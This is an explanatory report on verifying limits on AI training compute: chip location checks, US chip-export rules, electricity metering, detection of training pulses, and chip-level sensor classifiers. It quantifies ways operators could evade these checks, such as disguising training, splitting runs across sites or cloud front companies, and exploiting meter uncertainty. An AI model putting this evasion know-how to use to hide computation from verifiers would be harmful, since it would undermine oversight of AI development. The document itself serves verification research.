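According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says its tracking software relies on signed reports that work only on its two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. But FAI reports that a small team has demonstrated location checks on the older H100, and that an update to the chip's built-in software might be enough to add these checks to chips already sold. Smugglers are unlikely to install the update, but honest owners might, which would leave the verifier with fewer chips to look for.

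### American law and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

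The Chip Security Act may be less strict than its reputation. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a "chip security mechanism". Signal timing is one option, and a periodic audit at the customer's site is another. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill doesn't require these audits to be random or short-notice, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive. That objection seems right, and regulators could address it by choosing signal timing or making the audits unannounced.

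On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. Faisal describes this as the last approval needed to include it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

On November 30, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool combines readings from the servers with signal delays. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, but it hasn't said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse. The company will also keep sending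 people to customers' sites to check that its products are still there, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

### When the user is somewhere else

A location check can correctly show where chips are without showing who is using them, because people rarely need to be near the chips they use. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet and train a model on them without importing any, so the chips remain at their registered location.

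In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, issued a rule meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a license (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

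"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. Like the draft treaty's H100-equivalents, TPP depends on a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, 750 H100s would take more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is quite strict for limits like those in the American state laws. The same chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about fifteen days.

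The rule depends heavily on what the supplier knows. A front company with a respectable address could hide the real customer, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend searching company records for concealed owners. They note that these searches work before a sale but can't monitor a customer afterwards. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also describes an exemption for systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social media. Applying it requires knowing what kind of work the chips are doing, which can't be determined from the customer's name or the chips' location.

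Whether remote use of chips matters to an AI agreement depends on which countries have joined. If every country with large data centers takes part, the limit can apply to each site regardless of who rents it. If only the United States and China take part, either could rent chips in a country that hasn't joined, and counting the chips on its own territory would underestimate the most computing it could use.

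### Training spread over several sites

A developer could also divide a training run among several sites, each small enough to escape notice. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each have about the same total computing power as one site with 10,000, but each draws 1 megawatt instead of 10. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their changes from time to time.

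Spreading a training run across several sites slows it mainly because the chips have to wait for data to arrive. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, one full exchange over a connection of 25 gigabits a second takes about eleven minutes. If each training step takes ten seconds, exchanging after every step would leave the chips idle 98% of the time. Less frequent exchanges reduce the waiting, but the copies of the model diverge in between, and the developer may need extra computing to make up for it, though how much is uncertain for the largest models. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to use a few large data centers when nothing restricts them, which suggests that spreading a run out has some disadvantages. But they think a ban on large runs would push developers who cheat to spread their runs out, and that sites with around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. They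 conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centers.

More sites also mean more chances to get caught. If the verifier has an independent 10% chance of finding each site, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of ten (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). Finding one would reveal only a tenth of the chips if they were split evenly, but it would give inspectors somewhere to start.

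Renting from several cloud providers is simpler than building secret sites, and no single provider would see the whole run. Suppose a developer rents 2,000 H100s from each of five companies for 117 days. Each company records 5.6 million chip-hours, but together they supply 28 million, enough for 10^26 FLOP. The verifier could add up these figures, without learning anything about the weights, if all five companies reported the customer's name, the number of chips and the dates.

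Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing cloud companies supply to their customers, and rate them as moderately effective. The American rule adds up computing across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one. But a customer who spreads its rentals across unconnected cloud companies may stay below the threshold at each. Pooled records would let a verifier add up the rentals if the customer used its own name. If it rented through five front companies, the verifier would see five medium-sized customers and would have to discover that they had the same owner. The verifier would also need records from every large provider, including those in countries that have not joined the agreement.

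## Electricity meters: how much was computed, when, and whether it was training

At the site declared as inference-only, inspectors could find every chip in place and still not know what the chips had done for 90 days. An electricity meter gives some evidence, because its readings rise and fall with the work the chips do. A verifier can clamp one around a supply cable without opening a server.

Electricity meter readings are hard to convert into a number of operations. They are better evidence of when chips were working, and perhaps of whether they were training, than of how much they computed.

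### From electricity to operations

The calculation starts with energy use. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so adding up the power readings over a month gives the total in joules.

This example assumes 10,000 H100s that use 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the server, the network and the cooling. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts for an H100 server, or about 1.3 kilowatts for each of its eight chips. Cooling adds roughly a tenth if the site resembles the one in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), where Meta's engineers budgeted 300 kilowatts for cooling and other mechanical equipment for every 2.7 megawatts of computing.

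The 10,000 chips then draw 14 megawatts. Over 30 days, or 720 hours, the site uses

14 MW × 720 hours ≈ 10,000 MWh ≈ 3.6 × 10^13 joules.

Next, the verifier needs to know how many operations a joule pays for. An H100 at full speed performs about 10^15 operations a second and uses 1,400 joules in that second, which gives about 7.1 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. But chips rarely work at full speed, so the last step is to multiply by utilization. At 40%, the month's computing comes to

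3.6 × 10^13 J × 7.1 × 10^11 FLOP/J × 0.4 ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

| Utilization | FLOP from 10,000 MWh |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 2.6 × 10^25 |

The site could have done either half the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or 30% more than the threshold with the same electricity bill.

The meter contributed less to this answer than it seems, because the 1.4 kilowatts appears in both the energy and the FLOP per joule and cancels out. The answer is the compute ceiling from the chip inventory multiplied by a guess at utilization. A meter adds information only when its reading differs from what the site would draw with every chip busy.

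Electricity readings are easiest to interpret when a site is idle. Vercellino's team measured H100s at about 72 watts each when idle and 696 watts under a stress test. Four H100s and two ordinary processors in one server together drew about 420 watts idle and 3,460 watts at full load. If a site's computing equipment uses an eighth of its normal maximum for a month, the verifier can be fairly sure that no large training run took place there. The draft treaty requires an operator to switch off chips it can't account for, and the verifier can use a meter to confirm between inspections that they stayed off.

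Readings between idle and full power are harder to interpret. Vercellino and colleagues cite a test in which a busy H100 server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below its rating. A site at 82% of its rated power might therefore be working as hard as it can. (The lower figure comes to about 1 kilowatt per chip, which matches the estimate used earlier for hidden sites.)

A chip can also use less power without slowing down in proportion. Ardestani and colleagues run a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. They calculated that they would get the most computing from a fixed power supply by holding each chip to 80% of its maximum power and installing more chips. When they cut the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, a chip could still read its memory just as fast. For a job that spends most of its time waiting for memory, a site could use a sixth less power per chip and do about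 the same work.

The type of chip matters even more. Ardestani and colleagues found that a GB200 delivers about twice the performance per watt of an H100, so 10,000 megawatt-hours might mean 2 × 10^25 FLOP on GB200s instead of 10^25 on H100s. A verifier therefore needs a correct chip register to convert energy into operations.

A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but they also measure the cooling, which at Meta's site used more power in summer. Baker and colleagues suggest metering each server's supply, which leaves less other equipment to subtract. Sensors on individual chips would leave even less, but they are harder to install. The verifier should probably not rely on the sensors built into the racks' power supplies. Meta's engineers found that these consistently read too high, and corrected the readings using sensors on the panels that feed several racks. Inspectors would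 also have to look for generators and hidden cables that bypass the meters.

### Three ways to do the accounts

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to use meters and other external sensors for compute accounting (checking actual computing against declared computing). All three have to deal with uncertainty about utilization. They report that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. In the example above, the estimate would then range from under 3 × 10^23 to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

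Electricity use is hard to convert into an amount of training, partly because chips sometimes do the same calculation twice. Training first runs an example forward through the network to get an output, then works backward to find how each weight should change. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. The repeated operations use electricity but don't add to the training. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the total.

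Engineers therefore measure utilization in two ways. Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, counts only the useful operations, while hardware FLOP utilization, or HFU, also counts the repeated ones. A developer that repeats the whole forward pass and has an MFU of 45% would have an HFU of 60%.

| Method | What the operator must explain | How much the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Chip-hours in use | Declared useful operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU) |
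| Convert energy into operations | Operations estimated from the power readings | Declared useful operations × HFU ÷ MFU |
| Match power patterns | Chip-hours in use | Chip-hours whose power pattern fits a declared job |

To assume efficient work, the verifier only has to count the hours in which chips were on and working. The 10,000 H100s in the example supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose the operator declares a job of 10^25 useful operations. At an MFU of 50%, an H100 performs 1.8 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so the job explains

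10^25 ÷ (1.8 × 10^18) ≈ 5.6 million chip-hours.

The other 1.6 million have no explanation. At the same efficiency, they would be enough for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of secret work.

The operator may be honest, since at an MFU of 39% the declared job would have taken the whole month. If the verifier assumed 40%, the job would explain nearly all the chip-hours, but an operator that actually reached 50% could finish early, claim the full month, and have 1.4 million chip-hours to spare. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high MFU. To reduce false alarms, they suggest helping honest operators reach it, possibly with compensation. Operators might accept the help because higher efficiency saves them money, but a government might not want its engineers improving a rival's training software.

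A verifier who converts energy into operations doesn't have to guess how efficient the operator was, but does have to know how much energy each operation uses and decide how many repeated operations to allow. Suppose the power readings imply 1.3 × 10^25 operations and the operator declares 10^25 useful ones. Repeating 30% of the work would explain the difference, but if the operator repeated nothing, 3 × 10^24 operations are unaccounted for. The strictest rule would assume no repeats, which Baker and colleagues say would make training substantially less efficient. The method suits inference better, because inference normally has no repeats. Even then, a reading may fit several possible computations, with one total if the server was training and another if it was serving customers. The operator would have to show the results of one of them.

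To match power patterns, the verifier needs to know how a declared job's power should rise and fall. It could run the job on similar chips under its own control and compare the power record with the operator's. An operator might be able to compress a job into fewer chip-hours without changing its power pattern, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how practical that would be.

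### How much computing a meter can miss

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested the conversion from energy to operations on Nvidia's A100, the chip that preceded the H100. They start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The meter records only the power, and every quantity on the right can vary. Across the jobs tested on one chip, the energy per operation varied 25-fold, from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit calculations on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit calculations on numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as often as possible. Most of that range comes from the number of bits, though the values of the numbers also make nearly a twofold difference.

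If the verifier can confirm that the declared job used 16-bit numbers, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. It still has to accept a bill at the high end, because an honest job might cost that much. An operator whose declared job actually costs the low figure therefore has energy left over. The operations it could hide are at most

[(*r*_high − *r*_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] ÷ *r*_hidden,

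where *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation, and *r*_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues express hidden work as a share of the most work the chip could do in the period with 16-bit numbers. With a meter and a check on the number format, the upper bound is 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work in 8-bit arithmetic runs faster. The bound assumes that every condition favors the operator at once, which may not be possible. But when they ran pairs of jobs that used the same amount of energy, the job with hidden work in one pair did extra work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true maximum is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

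The 100,000 H100s at the site that declared only inference could perform at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic. If the A100 results carried over to H100s, which nobody has tested, those shares would correspond to the following amounts of hidden computation.

| What the verifier has | Share that could be hidden | FLOP that could be hidden at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Meter and a check on the number format | 0.41 to 1.16 | 3.2 × 10^26 to 9.0 × 10^26 |
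| The same, plus re-running the declared work at a known clock speed | up to 0.34 | up to 2.6 × 10^26 |
| The same, plus assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead | up to 0.059 | up to 4.6 × 10^25 |

Only the last row is low enough to rule out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the real 8-bit language-model layers in the experiment. Those layers used about five times as much as 8-bit calculations on zeros. The assumption seems reasonable, because calculations on zeros wouldn't train anything, but Kimpson and colleagues measured only two such configurations. Every row is far above the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

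The middle row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which affects how much energy each operation takes and can't be read from a power meter. If the clock speed is unknown, re-running the declared work leaves a hidden share of about 1, which is almost no improvement over the meter alone. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but nobody has a method ready to use.

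These results come from one chip model, measured in a laboratory with the chip's own energy counter. A meter at a real site would also measure cooling and power-supply losses, which would increase the uncertainty. On this evidence, an energy total doesn't rule out much when a site is busy.

### Checking the declared side

All three methods start with the operator's declaration of what it did. An operator could hide 3 × 10^24 FLOP by claiming that its permitted job was that much bigger, so someone has to check the declaration. Baker and colleagues propose checking it by running parts of the work again.

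For training, the operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through the run, along with the data and code. The verifier picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random. A computer that both sides trust starts from the earlier one, repeats the training in between, and compares its result with the later one. For inference, the trusted computer recomputes the model's answers to a random sample of requests. The verifier can check a climate simulation in much the same way, using its saved states in place of weights.

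The verifier repeats only a sample of the work, which keeps the extra computation manageable. Suppose an operator divides a run of 10^25 FLOP into 1,000 segments. Repeating 30 of them takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about nine days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization. If a tenth of the segments were false, 30 checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Sampling works badly if the falsified part of the record is all in one place. An operator might join the records of two different training runs, so that every segment is genuine except the one at the join. Checking 30 of 1,000 segments would have only a 3% chance of including that one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest running tests that need little computation on every segment, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the weights. They would also require the operator to start the run from random weights, use the data in a random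 order, and prove that it didn't choose either. These requirements make it harder to work backward from a finished model to a plausible history. Researchers have tested them only on a limited scale, and a random data order doesn't suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it trains.

For compute accounting, the verifier must also check that the declared work needed as much computing as the operator says. An operator could list the same job twice, or submit code full of calculations that it never ran. The verifier can catch the first by checking for duplicates. The second is harder to catch because someone has to examine the code and decide which parts were necessary.

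Honest results won't always match exactly, because training depends on the chip model and on small random differences in the order of calculations. The verifier has to accept some mismatch, but not so much that a false record passes.

Repeating a training step requires the weights, so they have to go into the sealed computer. This still counts as verification without access to the weights if the computer reports only a match or a mismatch. The power meter never handles the weights, but the verifier can't reconcile its readings with the operator's declaration without a machine that does. If the operator refuses to let its weights into the sealed computer, the verifier has only a chip count, an energy total and an unverified declaration.

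*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of a data center to record fingerprints of the data that passes. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and have the operator send the matching data to a sealed facility for checking. The fingerprints would make it harder for the operator to invent a record afterward, but the auditor would still depend on the facility.

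### Why training pulses

Meters may be more useful for finding out what kind of work the chips did. Training a large model on thousands of chips makes their power use rise and fall together, often about once a second.

The rhythm comes from how developers divide the work. In each training step, every chip processes its own share of the examples and works out how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results and apply the same update before any starts the next step. They draw a lot of power while calculating and much less while exchanging data or waiting for the slowest chip.

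The length of a step depends on the model, the amount of data per step and the number of chips. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a piece of text roughly the length of a short word. A model with 100 billion weights that processes 4 million tokens per step needs

6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^6 = 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilization perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the step takes about 0.6 seconds. The step would take about 6 seconds on the same chips for a model with ten times as many weights. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds for large H100 clusters.

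The swings are large enough to worry grid operators. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for equipment to smooth them, reports that big clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second at the end of a step. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, describe sustained swings of tens of megawatts, which could make a grid oscillate and even cause blackouts. They expect smaller swings from inference, because fewer servers work in step. Customers' requests also arrive at different times.

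Vercellino and colleagues recorded this kind of pattern while fine-tuning a language model on up to 16 servers with four H100s each, measuring power ten times a second. The power rose and fell with the training steps at every cluster size, and the swings grew more pronounced as they added servers. Sixty-four chips is a small cluster, but the result suggests that the swings don't average out as clusters grow.

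Monthly bills and hourly readings would miss these pulses, and may not show even roughly how a site divides its time between kinds of work. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) simulated sites that mix inference with jobs that can wait in a queue, using records of 44 million inference requests and 98,000 queued jobs. The queued jobs filled the gaps when customers were less active, so the mixed site often drew steadier power than a site doing only one kind of work. A steady load over the day is therefore poor evidence of training.

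### When a run started and stopped

A verifier can use meter readings to date a training run even when they don't show how large it was. In the tests by Vercellino and colleagues, power climbed for about three minutes while the servers loaded the model and data, then settled into the repeating pattern of fine-tuning. *EasyRider* notes that in large clusters power also drops every few minutes, when the chips save a checkpoint, restart or wait for a fault to clear. A training run that lasts for weeks should produce this pattern for weeks, and the verifier can compare when it starts and ends with the declared dates.

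The size of the pulses may also roughly indicate how many chips took part. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* puts the swing at 667 watts per H100, measured from the grid, so a 10-megawatt swing would mean about 15,000 chips. Running for 60 days at 40% utilization, they would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But in Ko and Zhu's (2025) model of training power, in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, power falls by only about 30% between calculations. The same swing would then require roughly twice as many chips, which would double the FLOP estimate. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to prove a violation, but a verifier could use it to decide which runs to examine first.

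Comparing meters at several sites might reveal a run spread between them. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, designed a method for grid operators that looks for data centers whose power changes together. It uses readings that electricity substations already take once a second. For *N* sites that vary by similar amounts, with the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, their index is

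(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *N*.

The index is about 0.33 for three unrelated sites and 0.87 for three sites with a correlation of 0.8. The method separated shared episodes from normal operation in tests on a grid simulator with three AI data centers. It would probably work less well on sites that exchange updates rarely to cope with slow connections, because each site would follow its own pattern between updates.

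### Detecting training with a meter

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) is the most direct attempt to use the pulses to detect hidden training. It simulates a data center that has declared that it is running inference. In half of the simulations the data center is mainly running inference, and in the other half it is running a large training job instead. Several small training and fine-tuning jobs run in the background in both cases. The verifier has five minutes of readings from a single meter.

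The pulse of a real training run drifts in frequency. For example, one overheating chip can slow every step for hours. Searching at one fixed frequency therefore doesn't work well, so the researchers borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as it drifts. The method cuts the readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strong each frequency is in each piece, and looks for the strongest path through all the pieces, with a penalty for large jumps in frequency. Training leaves a path that stands out from the background, while ordinary inference mostly doesn't.

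The method detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the operator did not try to hide them. The simpler fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately.

The meter can be fairly simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Two readings a second are also slow enough to keep the weights safe, based on the earlier upper bound on leaks.

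If a verifier tested each five-minute period separately with a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the results over a whole day and aim for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site per day. A verifier watching 1,000 sites would still get about one false alarm a day, which inspectors could probably handle.

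Some operators will try to hide training runs, but over a day the combined test still detected at least 87% of runs that used the strongest hiding strategy the researchers tried. In small training experiments, the strategies that hid runs best also needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If that held for large models, a run that normally takes 10^26 FLOP would take between 1.9 × 10^26 and 3.7 × 10^26, and the operator would have far more chip-hours to explain. Hiding from the pulse test would therefore make compute accounting easier. However, the experiments used a model with 30 million weights, and the extra computing needed could be quite different for one with a trillion.

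The study's main weakness is that nobody has tried the method on a real data center, so the 96% figure is a prediction from simulations. The simulated training follows Ko and Zhu's model, which draws on published measurements, but Ko and Zhu couldn't check it against readings from a large site because companies keep those private. The simulated inference has less evidence behind it, since Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves from what is known about how such systems schedule requests. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate would be higher. They plan to test the method on a cluster with an external meter.

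Power draw may also swing less at real sites than in simulations. Krajacic and colleagues want grid operators to be able to limit the swings, and *EasyRider* describes equipment to smooth them. Even if a data-center operator installed such equipment only to protect the grid, the verifier would lose the signal. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the equipment and the chips, though that would be harder if the equipment were inside the racks.

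Some training also pulses too slowly for the test, which covers only 0.3 to 1.7 pulses a second. A run with ten-second steps, for example, pulses 0.1 times a second. The verifier could search lower frequencies but would need to analyze longer stretches of readings.

Workloads that look like training are a harder problem, because the test detects a regular rhythm, which other work can also have. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that weren't training, including a repetitive scientific program, inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and a chip's power controller switching back and forth. Even with additional measures of the pattern, their classifiers labeled each of the five as training at least 97% of the time. Faster readings from the same kind of meter wouldn't fix this, since two jobs with the same power pattern produce the same record.

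Permitted training causes a similar difficulty. If an agreement allows fine-tuning or small training runs, a compliant site's power use will pulse regularly, and the pulses don't show whether a run exceeds the limit. An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to ask what was running at that time and place. The operator can answer by producing the records and letting the sealed computer repeat a sample of the work.

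## Readings taken at the chip, and whether they can be trusted

A meter on a data center's supply cable measures only the total power drawn by thousands of chips, whereas a sensor at each chip records that chip separately and gives more detail about what it is doing. Nvidia's chips already have several built-in sensors, and a verifier can clamp another around a chip's power cables.

In tests, readings taken at the chip have distinguished training from inference well. The bigger problem is trusting them, because the built-in sensors report through software that the operator controls.

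### What training looks like at one chip

A training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update. The two passes are mostly dense arithmetic, which keeps the chip's circuits busy and its current high. The update involves little arithmetic, but the chip has to read every weight from memory and write it back, so the circuits spend much of the time waiting and the current dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update distinguishes training more than any other part of the step.

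Inference has no backward pass and no weight update. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time, at a rate limited by the speed of its memory. Processing the prompt is a forward pass, so for a few seconds it can look much like training.

Knowing how hard a chip is working isn't enough to tell what it is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 286 deliberately difficult configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured the ratio of arithmetic to data moved. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. A classifier (a program that sorts readings into categories) also has to look at how the readings change over time.

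Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference because it also runs a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that no operator can remove this difference. That seems right, but a verifier reading these sensors can't see how many tokens the chip processed, and training on a million tokens could use the same energy as running inference on three million.

### Two experiments

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters built into Nvidia chips, reading them once a second. The counters cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data the chip sends and receives. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the data-center B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

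The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees fitted to labeled examples. It correctly judged whether a chip was training in 98.2% of 30-second windows. It caught 98.9% of the training and had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million readings a second. The traces covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 kinds of non-AI work. Another random forest sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models left out of its training data. Labeling every trace "training" would have been 55% accurate.

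| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nine built-in counters | One clamped current probe |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million |
| Chips | Nine models, up to eight chips at once | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 930 traces, about 78 minutes |
| Time per judgment | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Categories | Training or not | Training, inference or non-AI |
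| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |

The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, since sorting into three categories is harder than sorting into two. But both studies suggest that a verifier doesn't need very fast sensors. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95%.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the built-in counters on unfamiliar chips. They left each chip model out of the training examples in turn, and the classifier was still right at least 99% of the time on that model. It had probably seen the same jobs on other chips, though, so this was an easier test than classifying unfamiliar jobs.

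Both teams also tried to disguise training as permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught an average of 92.2% of disguised training when it had not been trained on that disguise, but only 43% to 87% in the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. Their classifier caught 48% to 88% of the training that used the hardest disguise to detect, or at least 98% with an extra rule.

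At the upper end of that range, a training run would take more than three times as many chip-hours, and the operator would have to explain the extra hours. In the hardest cases for the built-in counters, the operator was assumed to have studied an earlier version of the classifier. That gives the verifier a reason to keep its classifier secret, but operators will then find it harder to check that the classifier is fair.

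### Why the accuracy may not carry over

Neither experiment resembles a large commercial site. One used at most eight chips at a time, and the other used a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference traces covered only prompt reading, whereas a real service also generates answers.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from an H200. The version fitted to both disguised training and ordinary work caught all three hidden runs in one test, but it labeled every sample of permitted prompt reading as training. The version fitted only to ordinary work wrongly flagged 2.4% of the prompt reading, but it missed one of the hidden runs completely. A verifier could not have predicted from the versions themselves which mistake to expect.

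The language model in these recordings had only 168 million weights, which may partly explain the result. The result still suggests that a false-alarm rate depends heavily on the mix of workloads it is measured on. The rate at a real site could be much higher or lower than the 3.06% Rahman and Tajdari measured.

Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for a large commercial data center. Companies with enough chips to measure one are reluctant to say what each chip was doing, and researchers who can label their jobs have few chips. One proposal is a public observatory, in which publicly funded computing centers would publish telemetry from known kinds of jobs. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer could be a good place to start. It has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and trains Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are public, so there is less to keep secret. The published telemetry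 would help researchers measure false alarms at a realistic scale. It would reveal less about operators who cheat, since they would be unlikely to volunteer their data.

### False alarms among 100,000 chips

Suppose the site with 100,000 chips that declared only inference is honest, and a verifier judges each chip once a day. At the measured false-alarm rate, it gets

100,000 × 0.0306 = 3,060 false flags a day.

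If it judged every chip every 30 seconds, it would get about 8.8 million. Inspectors could not investigate even the smaller number one by one.

The verifier can wait for several flags on the same chip before reacting. If the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong reading doesn't make the next more likely, the chance that a chip that isn't training gets three false flags in three readings is 0.0306^3, or about 0.003%. The table compares three rules, assuming one reading a day. The last two columns show how many of the chips that train throughout the period each rule would catch, first when a single reading detects 99% of training and then when disguise reduces this to 43%.

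| Rule | False flags among 100,000 chips | Caught at 99% per reading | Caught at 43% per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, flagged | 3,060 | 99% | 43% |
| Three readings, all flagged | 3 | 97% | 8% |
| Thirty readings, at least eight flagged | fewer than 1 | over 99% | 98% |

A month of readings would be enough to catch even well-disguised training with almost no false alarms. Using a full day of readings similarly helped Kimpson and colleagues detect training from whole-site meters, where the best disguise could hide it in up to 73% of single five-minute periods.

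However, the errors at a real site would not be independent. If 3% of the chips spend every day processing long prompts, which looks like training, the verifier will flag the same 3,000 chips every day. A month of readings would then leave about as many false flags as a single day. The verifier would need other evidence, such as the results of re-running some of the declared work in a sealed computer. Once it had confirmed that the job was permitted, it could add the job to the classifier's examples.

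A run can also end before the month is over. All 100,000 chips working together could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. If the run were well disguised, most of the chips would be flagged fewer than eight times.

Counting flags across the whole site helps detect short runs. A run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy the 100,000 chips for only 2.8 hours, too little to find by compute accounting. But if the verifier read each chip at a random time each day, it would read about 12% of them during the run. If the run were not disguised, this would add about 11,000 flags to the usual 3,060. The normal total would vary by only about 55 from day to day if the errors were independent.

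This is a large improvement on chip counts and energy totals. But a customer starting a large new job could cause the same jump, so the verifier would still have to ask what happened.

### Comparing a chip with a record of its permitted work

Kimpson tested a method that doesn't rely on examples of training. The verifier records a chip's current while the operator runs each declared job, and later flags any current readings that don't resemble those recordings. The verifier doesn't have to anticipate how an operator might hide training, because hidden work must resemble a declared job to avoid being flagged, which is harder than merely not looking like training.

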